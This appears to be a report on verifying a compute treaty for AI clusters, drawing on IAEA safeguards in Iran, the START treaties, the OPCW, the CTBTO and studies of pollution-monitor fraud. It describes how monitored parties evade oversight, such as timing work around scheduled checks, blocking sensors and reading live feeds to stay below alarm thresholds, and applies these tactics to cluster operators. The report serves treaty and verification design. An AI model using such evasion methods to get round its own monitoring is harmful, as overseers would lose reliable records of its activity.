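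At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, recorded and measured stocks never match exactly, because every measurement has an error. The agency measures discrepancies in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Unexplained chip-hours in a cluster's declaration pose the same problem.

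Nuclear material accounts cover only what a state has declared. In the early 1990s, the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea showed how much they could leave out. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign. A state with a protocol updates a declaration each year, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and plans for new facilities, and reports exports of specialised equipment every quarter. Inspectors can ask to visit places that hold no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice.

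By June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force, according to the IAEA director general's yearly report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). With a protocol, the agency can eventually conclude that all of a state's nuclear material, not only the declared material, is in peaceful use. Reaching this "broader conclusion" can take years. For 2025, the agency reached it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to an EU statement. It is therefore difficult to establish that a state has declared everything, even for a material that leaves radioactive traces.

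Instruments monitor nuclear facilities between inspectors' visits. In 2023 the agency had 1,376 cameras at these facilities and verified 26,000 seals. If a seal on a container of plutonium is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Detectors beside a doorway or a pipe can record whether radioactive material has passed. Together these devices maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nothing has changed since the last inspection. According to an explanation of inspectors' equipment published by Georgia Tech, this continuity ends when someone breaks a seal or removes a camera.

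### Deadlines based on the time to make a bomb

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how quickly a state could turn each kind of material into a weapon. It estimates a conversion time, the time needed to make the material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials, and made the other parts of the weapon. The agency then sets a timeliness goal, the longest time that should pass before it detects the diversion of one significant quantity.

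| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as pure oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Spent fuel takes longer than metal to convert for use in a weapon because it is intensely radioactive and a state would first have to extract the plutonium chemically. A state would have to enrich natural or low-enriched uranium to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235.

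The agency's detection goals are of the same order of magnitude as the conversion times, but not shorter. If inspectors came every 30 days and a state diverted plutonium metal on a random day, it would have at least a 67 per cent chance of finishing the metal parts before the next visit. The same calculation applies to a training run between two quarterly declarations. The agency accepted this weakness for the most dangerous material because more frequent visits would be expensive and intrusive. Cameras and seals reduce the risk because they can deter a diversion and help inspectors reconstruct it.

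The agency can also relax its goals where it has reached the broader conclusion, under a lighter regime called integrated safeguards. The goal for spent fuel can then be a year instead of three months, because the agency has found no sign of a secret plant that could extract the plutonium. By one estimate, this change saved several hundred days of inspection at power reactors.

The IAEA applies similar reasoning to whole countries. It estimates how long a state would need to complete each possible route to a bomb, classing routes of up to two years as near-term and routes of five years or more as long-term. It checks shorter routes more often and more intensively. A compute treaty could likewise check large clusters more often than small ones.

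### From a camera in a plant to Vienna

The IAEA began sending readings from field equipment to its headquarters in 1998, a practice it calls remote data transmission. In a typical setup, a camera in a sealed housing takes pictures at set intervals. Electronics inside the housing sign and encrypt each picture before it leaves. The camera keeps a copy in its memory, and a computer in a sealed cabinet at the plant usually collects the pictures from several devices.

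The data then travels through an encrypted connection to Vienna or a regional office. There, software checks the signatures, decrypts the files and combines the records from cameras, seals and radiation detectors. An inspector reviews anything that looks unusual and compares it with the operator's declaration. If the connection fails, copies remain stored at the plant, and the agency can retrieve them later or collect them at the next visit.

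The devices also send health messages on such things as power supply, battery, storage and whether anyone has opened the housing. Technicians can therefore learn of a camera failure weeks before an inspector would discover it. The messages could also suit a state that won't let pictures leave the country, because the agency would at least know the recorder was working.

In the 2025 report, the director general gives two main reasons for remote transmission. It saves inspectors from having to collect data at the plant, and it shows early when equipment is deteriorating. Faster detection of a violation is not among these reasons, which makes sense when the shortest deadline for detection is a month. The agency is also developing software for analysis in near real time, starting with the spent fuel repository at Onkalo in Finland and two facilities in Japan. The Onkalo software was still a prototype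 in 2024-25.

From July 2024 to June 2025, the agency's digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended detectors had an availability above 99.9 per cent. The agency attributes this reliability to backup components and preventive maintenance. It calculates availability as one minus the number of failures divided by the number of uses. This doesn't measure the share of time the equipment was recording, so it can't show whether probes on a large AI site would record enough chip-hours. The agency's equipment and other safeguards items, 55,600 in all, cost over €259 million.

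Most of the places that the IAEA checks send it no data remotely. In 2023, 165 of the 1,367 facilities and other locations did, or about 12 per cent, up from 159 in 2022. An earlier IAEA fact sheet, reproduced by the American Nuclear Society, gave 137 out of 1,314, or about 10 per cent. The 12 per cent understates coverage of the important sites, because the total includes many places with only small amounts of material, where a permanent camera would be hard to justify.

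Remote monitoring dates from 1998 but has grown slowly. In 2022 the IAEA received about 1,790 data streams from only 32 states. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, the agency's list of funding priorities, includes expanding remote monitoring, partly because feeds keep working when inspectors can't travel. In 2021 alone, COVID-19 quarantines added 2,136 days to inspectors' time in the field. The director general also credits remote data, unattended detectors and cameras with preserving continuity of knowledge at Ukrainian plants that inspectors had trouble reaching during the war.

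### Whether remote data reduces inspections

Sending data to Vienna should reduce inspection work at nuclear plants. The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours on one day.

A 2024 journal study tested the claim with regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same. The data were the agency's published yearly figures from 1980 to 2022, and the outcome was the number of person-days of inspection. The first model included three innovations that were supposed to reduce that number:

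- the number of remote data streams
- the number of states under integrated safeguards
- extra money that member states gave voluntarily

The model also included four factors that could increase the work: the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the number of Additional Protocols. It included the calendar year to allow for general growth.

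Each additional state under integrated safeguards was clearly associated with fewer inspections, at about 176 fewer person-days a year. Voluntary funding made no measurable difference. Each remote data stream was associated with about 2.5 more person-days of inspection, and this result was statistically significant in two of the three models. The third model included only the strongest factors, and remote data was not among them.

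As a check, the study used the number of inspections instead of person-days. None of the three innovations was statistically significant in the full model. In a model with only the innovations and the year, integrated safeguards were associated with about ten fewer inspections per state, and remote data was again associated with slightly more.

The feeds are unlikely to have caused the extra inspections. At 2.5 person-days each, 1,790 streams would have added about 4,500 person-days, almost a third of the days inspectors spent in the field in 2023. The study suggests instead that inspectors used the time they saved for other tasks. Another possible explanation is that the agency installs feeds at the plants that need the most inspection, such as those that process plutonium. The data can't separate these explanations, because there are only 43 yearly points and many factors rose together.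 The agency also changed how it counted remote monitoring, sometimes reporting facilities and sometimes states or individual systems.

Person-days also exclude the work of analysts in Vienna, so the study couldn't measure the work that feeds move from the plant to headquarters. It also didn't test whether feeds made safeguards more effective. Still, the result gives designers of a compute treaty reason to be cautious about promising that live feeds would cover their own cost by replacing inspectors. The biggest measured saving came from fuller declarations and wider access, which let the agency reach the broader conclusion and visit less often. However, Additional Protocols were associated with more person-days in all three models, before any offset from the lighter regime.

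### Iran's monitoring from 2015 to 2022

Iran's case shows what can happen to a monitoring system when the host government no longer wants it. Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since the 1970s. In July 2015 it also accepted much closer monitoring, in return for sanctions relief, in a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Among other limits, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, whereas weapons usually need about 90 per cent.

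The IAEA installed online enrichment monitors at the Natanz plant to check this limit. A detector on a pipe counted gamma rays from the uranium-235 in the gas, while other sensors measured pressure and temperature to work out the total amount of gas in the pipe. The ratio of uranium-235 to total gas gave the enrichment level continuously. Inspectors had previously depended on gas samples, which took time to analyse. The deal provided for the monitors and electronic seals to communicate with inspectors within the nuclear sites, so monitoring was continuous but did not include a live feed to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

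In Iran, the IAEA also monitored things that contained no uranium, including the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Ordinary safeguards focus on nuclear material, so this monitoring depended mainly on the nuclear deal. Over 250 people worked in the IAEA office that handled verification in Iran.

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law that required the government to stop the extra monitoring if the sanctions stayed in place. Just before the law took effect on 23 February 2021, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, negotiated a temporary arrangement in Tehran. The agency's equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran would give the recordings to the agency if the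 United States lifted its sanctions, and erase them if it did not.

Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement to 24 June 2021. In September they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the memory cards, which would stay in Iran under both sides' seals. The agency therefore had working devices but couldn't examine the recordings. After an attack in June 2021 damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, Iran removed the cameras there. One of them had been destroyed, and the IAEA later reported that its memory was missing.

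In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitors at Natanz. Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to restore its continuity of knowledge unless the equipment went back within three or four weeks. It didn't, and the agency later concluded that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

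Iran still allowed the inspections that its original safeguards agreement required, and inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to the underground plant at Fordow, they found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without reporting it. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, which Iran described as an unintended fluctuation.

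### The loss of access since June 2025

IAEA inspections in Iran were almost daily until Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began its attacks the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for safety reasons, according to the chronology in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian text of an IAEA report. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

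Inspections then partly resumed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for them. On 19 November Grossi told the board that inspectors had been back to many facilities that the attacks hadn't hit (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. In a February 2026 letter, quoted in the IAEA's June report (IAEA, 2026), Iran wrote that the threats against it made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". After a second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February, the agency again stopped verifying anything in Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American think tank.

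Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Grossi wrote in a report dated 13 November 2026 that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The agency doesn't know the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The 60 per cent material contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities at 25 kilograms each. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to check the material for 17 months.

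The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about shortly before the June 2025 attacks, or whether the plant holds nuclear material, and no inspector has ever been there, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. A state's announcement that a site exists is of little use to the treaty body until someone can go there. Iran has said that inspections won't resume until the causes of the crisis are resolved, above all the American military threat. Grossi has proposed returning in "incremental steps".

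### Monitoring that the host can switch off

In 2021 Iran stopped handing over recordings to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which it could do without defeating any encryption or tampering with a seal. A live feed to the agency's headquarters in Vienna would have provided every reading up to the moment Iran ended the transmission, and would have shown at once that it had ended. The agency would still have had no later readings, and it already knew in February 2021 that Iran was withholding data. Faster transmission would have limited the evidence that Iran could hold back, but it wouldn't have given anyone the power to restore access.

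The loss of monitoring did not prove that Iran was building a bomb. Iran said it was responding to the American withdrawal, and the deal that gave it benefits in return for the extra monitoring was already failing. The Security Council referral came more than five years after Iran first withheld the recordings, and followed a dispute that also involved undeclared material and bombed sites. A compute treaty could fail in the same way if one side accepted live feeds in return for a benefit, such as access to chips, and the other side later withdrew that benefit. To avoid years of argument, the treaty would need to specify in advance what happens when a feed stops.

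Iran offered the recordings in return for an end to sanctions, and the agency couldn't check whether any were missing. A compute treaty that let operators store raw data on site would face this risk even if the treaty body held hashes, because a hash can't replace data that the operator refuses to hand over.

Inspections under the older agreement preserved much of the agency's knowledge between 2021 and June 2025. The two kinds of access had different legal foundations, so Iran could drop the extra monitoring without giving up the inspections. The agency lost this source of knowledge when the war made inspections dangerous and Iran suspended all cooperation. North Korea had ended all access earlier. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), the IAEA has not been able to apply safeguards there since April 2009 and depends on satellite images and public information.

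### How well the comparison fits AI clusters

Many IAEA cameras are installed where nothing should happen, so their pictures are easy to review. In a sealed store of spent fuel, today's picture should look like yesterday's, and movement is a reason to investigate. The agency now uses image-recognition software to help review pictures at seven facilities in Canada. A rival could learn very little from pictures of a sealed store, except that the containers are still there.

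A working AI cluster is busy all the time, so a sensor has to distinguish permitted jobs from forbidden ones. The same readings can reveal to a rival when the owner trains models and how heavily customers use them. The enrichment monitors used in Iran are a closer precedent for monitoring a cluster than cameras are, because they took measurements while the plant was running. But the nuclear deal limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, and the monitors measured enrichment directly. The equivalent for AI would be a secure counter of training FLOP in every chip, which doesn't exist yet.

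| | Camera on a sealed store | Enrichment monitor on a pipe | Power sensor on an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted activity | Nothing moves | Enrichment up to the limit | Inference, approved training and other work |
| Sign of a violation | Movement or a broken seal | A reading above the limit | A pattern that matches no declared job |
| What a rival could learn | That the containers are in place | How the plant is running | Workload, timing and perhaps the kind of model |
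| What inspectors can check after a gap | Count and measure the containers | Measure the uranium that remains | Count the chips |

The difference in the last row is the most important. Uranium is still there to measure after a camera stops, so if Iran let inspectors in tomorrow, they could weigh what was there and compare it with the 2025 figures, although damage to the sites would make this slow and any shortfall hard to explain. After a gap in monitoring at an AI cluster, inspectors could count the chips but not the computations they had run, and finding no copy of a trained model at the site would not prove that none had been trained there.

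AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because chips and centrifuges are both equipment that a state can use for permitted or forbidden work. The International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge production after 2021. Even before the war, it couldn't rebuild its record by inspecting the declared plants alone, because Iran might have put other machines elsewhere. For a compute treaty, cameras and seals that show chips haven't left a building may therefore be more valuable than they seem.

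The nuclear schedule is also much slower. The IAEA's detection goals range from about one to four times the conversion time, a ratio that would allow between one and five days to detect the 28-hour run on the specimen cluster. A nuclear diversion detected after four weeks can still leave time to act, because a state with the metal parts of one bomb still has to assemble and deliver it, and probably wants more than one. But someone can copy a finished model and send it abroad in hours, so a treaty body would need a stricter ratio, at least on large clusters.

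The IAEA's experience also comes mostly from countries that have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily, and according to an IAEA summary of its 2024 work, the agency draws conclusions only about selected facilities there. American and Chinese clusters would matter most under a compute treaty. The United States has invited the agency to monitor plutonium that it plans to bury permanently, and the agency has installed cameras and detectors at the site that will ship it. That plutonium has no customers and no further use, so the US government's acceptance of the cameras is little evidence of whether it would accept sensors on American companies' data centres.

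## Evidence from other treaties and from air-pollution monitoring

The United States and Russia have accepted much closer checks on weapons still in service. Their treaties on long-range missiles and bombers required both scheduled reports and prompt notices of particular events, and for 21 years American inspectors worked at the gate of a Russian missile factory.

### Missiles and bombers

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was in force from 1994 to 2009. Every six months the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations, and reported changes in between. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk, where Russia assembles long-range missiles, and checked what left the plant.

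START I also covered telemetry, the readings a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. With a few exceptions, neither side could encrypt these signals, and each gave the other recordings after its tests. Telemetry comes from inside a secret weapon, so it is a closer precedent for readings from a working chip than a storeroom camera is. But the telemetry came from occasional test flights, and the other side could already pick up the broadcasts with its own antennas.

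New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had these reporting duties:

| Duty | Timing |
|---|---|
| Full list of missiles, launchers, bombers and bases | Every six months |
| Notice of a change, such as a missile's move to another base | Usually within five days |
| Notice that a new solid-fuel missile would leave its factory | At least 48 hours before |
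| On-site inspections | Up to 18 a year |
| Telemetry recordings | Up to five launches a year, the same number from each side |

In the treaty's first 12 years the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notices, or almost six a day. Each therefore had a nearly current list of the other's forces without a live feed. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, which inspectors could compare with the list.

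At a missile base, the hosts had to tell the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile there carried before they knew which missile the inspectors would check. The inspectors then chose one and counted its warheads. Inspectors at an AI cluster could copy this by asking the operator to state what every chip was doing at that moment, then choosing a few chips to examine.

The permanent American presence at Votkinsk, which Russia had come to regard as one-sided, ended when START I expired in December 2009. New START relied on the 48-hour notice instead. This was reasonable for missiles, because they take months to build and satellites can see silos and submarine bases. The chip register and 14-day transfer notices in the MIRI draft follow a similar pattern and suit chips for a similar reason. But monitoring under START I and New START did not have to detect an activity that could begin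 and end within a day.

Reporting under New START also depended on continued political agreement. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and notices. The US State Department still judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits during 2023, though it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021.

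### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare each year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) what their chemical industries have done with listed chemicals. These declarations are due within 90 days of the end of the year they cover, so a batch made in January might not appear in one until almost 15 months later. For the more sensitive chemicals, states also declare their plans before the year begins.

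Before the pandemic, OPCW inspectors made about 240 visits a year to the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. That averages one visit per site about every 20 years, although inspectors visit the highest-risk plants much more often.

The same treaty required far closer monitoring where chemical weapons already existed. While states destroyed their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes in all, inspectors were present at the destruction plants and used instruments to monitor the work continuously. One diverted container would have been a usable weapon, whereas a company that wanted to misuse an ordinary plant would first have had to make the agent. A compute treaty could make a similar distinction, since a quarterly return may be enough for a small university cluster, while a site that could finish a banned run within hours may need continuous monitoring.

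Annual declarations suit chemicals partly because production leaves physical evidence. Inspectors can sample pipes and waste long after a batch is finished, but a training run leaves no such residue in a cluster.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients to the OPCW in 2013, then amended the declaration repeatedly as inspectors found gaps. UN and OPCW investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, and concluded that the sarin probably came from ingredients in its original stockpile. More frequent declarations would not have fixed this, because Syria misled the OPCW by leaving things out.

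The convention's remedy for omissions is the challenge inspection. Any member state can call for one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, every council member has to agree before a challenge inspection can begin. No state has ever called for one under the convention, even though its rule is easier to meet.

### Listening for nuclear tests

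The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the largest live data feed of any arms-control agreement. The treaty isn't in force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, haven't done so. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, operates its monitoring network anyway.

More than 300 facilities collect the data, according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Seismic stations record ground vibrations, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show whether an explosion was nuclear. The stations sign their data digitally, and the network has to deliver it within seconds.

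Computers then work out which signals came from the same event. They send member states a first list one hour after an event and fuller lists after four and six hours. Analysts correct these lists and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Radioactive material may take days or weeks to drift to a station, and the laboratory work and review add several more days.

Analysts of nuclear-test data need longer to finish their review than the specimen cluster would need for a banned 28-hour run. That delay is tolerable for nuclear tests because nobody can stop an explosion that the sensors have already registered. The stations record continuously because a test's signal passes within minutes and can't be recovered later. Fast transmission still helps, because some of the gases that reveal a test decay within weeks and an inspection team would need to arrive before they disappear.

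Data traffic between the CTBTO's stations, Vienna and the member states averages a little over 30 gigabytes a day. A single site of 100,000 AI chips would produce more than ten times as much if it sent readings from the counters inside its chips.

States accept the feed largely because the sensors observe the environment rather than secret facilities. A seismometer in Russia picks up earthquakes and explosions all over the world and reveals little about activity at the nearest military laboratory. Hosting one is a much smaller concession than accepting the on-site inspections that Washington and Moscow disagreed over in 1963. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* also lists the monitoring facilities in an annex, so no state need worry that the organisation will later put one somewhere more sensitive.

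In return, each member gets full access to the data from every station in the network, even if it hosts only a few. National tsunami-warning centres are also connected to the network. The CTBTO supplies the analysis, but governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site on the White Sea killed at least five people. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that some of the seven radioactivity detectors Russia hosts then stopped transmitting, which raised concerns that the government was withholding evidence. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, four stations had stopped transmitting, and two of them were working again by 20 August.

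The lost readings mattered less than they would at an AI cluster, because stations in other countries can detect seismic waves and radioactive air that drifts across borders. A sensor on a cluster's power supply covers only that cluster, so if the host disconnects the sensor, no foreign sensor can replace its readings.

### Air sampling one day in six

None of these treaties shows what would have happened if states had reported more or less often. Air-pollution monitoring is a better test, because regulators have measured the same pollutants on different schedules while satellites observed the air every day.

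In the United States, technicians measure fine dust by drawing air through a filter and sending the filter to a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites do this only one day in six, and it publishes the dates before the year begins. The agency estimated in 1993 that this schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day, using data from 2001 to 2013. The satellite passed over at about 10.30 each morning and measured how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Pollution was roughly level on the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth.

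| Site | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| The same, after a month above the annual limit | More than 7% |
| Monitored one day in three | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day | None detected |
| Former one-in-six site, after it closed | None detected |

The monitoring schedule very probably causes the gap, since weather and ordinary business don't follow a six-day cycle. The gap also disappeared when monitoring sites closed. Zou found no gap around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

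Local governments seem to have helped arrange the clean days. They face penalties when a county breaks the limit, and they can issue air-quality warnings that ask residents to drive less. Zou found that warnings were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days. Large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common where many people worked in wood-product factories, which run at only about 60 per cent of capacity and so can move work to another day. Coal power plants often run around the clock and have less freedom to do this. An AI cluster can switch jobs in minutes, so its operator would find it even easier to move work to another day.

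The small average effect, 1.6 per cent, would be a poor forecast of cheating under a compute treaty because most counties had little reason to cheat. The effect was more than four times larger where officials had to worry about a limit, and a government that wanted a banned model would have a much stronger motive.

If inspectors checked the specimen cluster one day in six on published dates, the operator could fit four complete 28-hour runs between two checks. Unannounced checks at the same rate would still miss most 28-hour runs. Each run touches at least two calendar days. If each day had an independent one-in-six chance of a check, inspectors would have a (5/6)², or 69 per cent, chance of missing a run that touched two days. To catch 95 per cent of such runs, they would have to check about 78 per cent of all days, and continuous recording would then be simpler. Zou also doubts that a random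 calendar would stay secret, because local staff have to know when to put in the filters.

### Automatic reporting in China

Until about 2012, city environmental bureaus in China collected air-pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Bureau officials' careers depended partly on clean air. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent hourly readings directly to the environment ministry and the public.

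In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the pollution reported just before and just after Chinese stations switched to automatic monitoring. They used exact switch dates for 654 stations in 123 cities and adjusted for season and weather. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35 per cent of the average level after the switch. Satellite readings showed no jump, so the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier.

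The under-reporting varied by city. Greenstone and colleagues analysed 74 cities separately and found a statistically significant rise in 33, with larger rises tending to occur in poorer and more polluted cities. Sulphur dioxide readings, which rarely affected a city's published pollution score, didn't change significantly. Officials apparently falsified the number their superiors judged them on, so a treaty body should be most suspicious of the declared figure that decides compliance, such as the split between training and inference.

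This is the strongest evidence available that automation reduces false reporting, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of speed. Cities were already reporting daily figures, and the instruments for PM10 stayed the same, but several other things changed at once. Readings arrived in real time, software compared neighbouring stations, and a valid daily average needed 20 hours of data instead of 12. Greenstone and colleagues checked that the stricter data rule alone didn't produce the jump, but their design can't separate the effect of faster transmission from the effect of removing the officials who used to handle the data. A sealed recorder at an AI cluster would also keep officials from handling the data, even if inspectors collected it only once a quarter.

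Fast data can also improve enforcement. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that real-time monitors in China led officials to take more and better-targeted action against local polluters, and that total pollution fell.

### Tampering with live instruments

Officials who could no longer edit the figures could still interfere with the air being sampled. In early 2016, four government employees in Xi'an tampered with air monitors 28 times in about a month, often by stuffing cotton into the samplers, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). At another site, an official moved two samplers out of view of the security cameras and put cotton in them. Less than two days later, pollution readings there were a quarter or less of those at other sites in the same district. Ministry staff in Beijing noticed the odd readings, and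 courts sent seven people to prison for 15 to 22 months.

Live data helped the ministry catch the local officials, but the officials could use it too. On the morning of 6 March, one of them saw in the data that pollution was high and gave an employee some cotton. At an AI cluster, an operator who can read the outgoing feed could see how close a disguised job was to raising an alarm.

In late 2015 the central government decided to remove the stations from local control, and six private firms took them over during 2016. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then bought more from the firms that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had given its own monitoring firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5 per cent. After these contracts, reported pollution fell while satellite readings didn't change. The working paper estimates that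 collusion cancelled 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities concerned. The range is wide and satellite measurements are imprecise, but the finding suggests that a treaty should bar companies that service its sensors from doing other business with the cluster's owner.

Since late 2013 many large Chinese polluters have had to publish hourly readings from automatic chimney monitors. In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide for existing coal power plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares the chimney readings with satellite measurements around 35 power plants far enough from others for the comparison to work.

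| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Strictest regions | 50 | −50.9% | No significant change |

These are logarithmic changes, so the 50.9 per cent is a fall of about 40 per cent in ordinary terms. The two sources roughly agree in most regions and match almost exactly for the most isolated plants. In the strictest regions, the chimney monitors recorded a large improvement that the satellite didn't detect.

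Plants may have falsified or left out data, or moved work to boilers without monitors. Karplus and colleagues can't tell which, and the result for the strictest regions is based on only 190 monthly observations, compared with 711 elsewhere. Many plants in those regions published readings above the new limit, so cheating was not universal. But the pattern fits the incentives, because the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit. Under a compute treaty, the penalty for tampering with a sensor should be at least as severe as the penalty for an illegal training run.

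Gaps in the data also deserve suspicion. In the strictest regions, plants often reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing readings. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found evidence that some American local authorities shut monitors down when they expected bad air.

### How clusters differ from the air

Researchers could expose most of this cheating because satellites measured the same air independently. No outside instrument can check an AI cluster in this way. A satellite may show that a data centre is producing heat, but a banned run can produce about as much heat as the inference it replaces. The treaty body would need a second set of instruments of its own, such as a building meter whose total should match the sum of the readings from the probes on the chips.

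Comparing neighbouring sites, which exposed the cotton in Xi'an's air monitors, would also work less well for AI clusters. Nearby air stations should give similar readings because air moves around a city, but two clusters can be doing different work. Within a cluster, chips that share a job should give similar readings, so a single blocked probe would stand out. If the operator interfered with every probe in the same way, this comparison would not reveal it.

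Pollution also does its harm gradually. Stuffing cotton into an air sampler for a few hours hardly changes a city's yearly average, so officials have to keep tampering to stay under the limit, which gives investigators many chances to catch them. By contrast, an operator with 10,000 chips would have to defeat the sensors for only 28 hours to complete a banned training run.

In the Chinese case, the government that received the data could imprison the officials who falsified it. A treaty body that found a blocked sensor in an American or Chinese data centre would have to take the matter to a council where both countries hold vetoes.

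## Sovereignty and secrecy objections to live feeds

Live feeds would require governments to allow monitoring instruments into their data centres. Many would refuse, and not only because they wanted to cheat. Under the MIRI draft, the US and Chinese governments would receive everything the treaty body receives, so a live feed from a data centre in either country would also go to that country's main rival.

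### What each sensor could tell a rival

The building meter measures only total power, but its readings could still reveal the size and timing of a training run. In the specimen cluster, Run A used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips for 150 hours. A chip's power falls by about 210 watts whenever it exchanges results, so the run would make the building's power pulse by about 210 kilowatts. An analyst could divide 210 kilowatts by 210 watts to get 1,000 chips, and read the start and finish times off the record. At the usual rate per chip, that comes to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the same figure as in the declaration. The estimate would be rough, because the efficiency of chips varies so much, but the analyst would have it on the day the run ended. Breaks in the pulse would also show when the run crashed and how long the engineers took to restart it.

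The table gives similar inferences for the other sensors, based on what each one measures. The experiments described earlier tested how well sensors detect training, not what else a rival could extract.

| Source | What a rival could infer | Most sensitive possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Counters inside each chip | Which chips are busy, idle or broken, and how much memory a job fills | The size of the models and how well engineers have tuned the software |
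| Current probe on each chip | Whether each chip is training, running inference or doing other work | Which particular model is running, if its pattern is recognisable |
| Building meter | Start, finish and rough size of large runs, and daily swings in demand | A surge in military or intelligence use |
| Network tap | How the chips divide a job, and a sample of the data they exchange | Code, customers' data or parts of the model itself |
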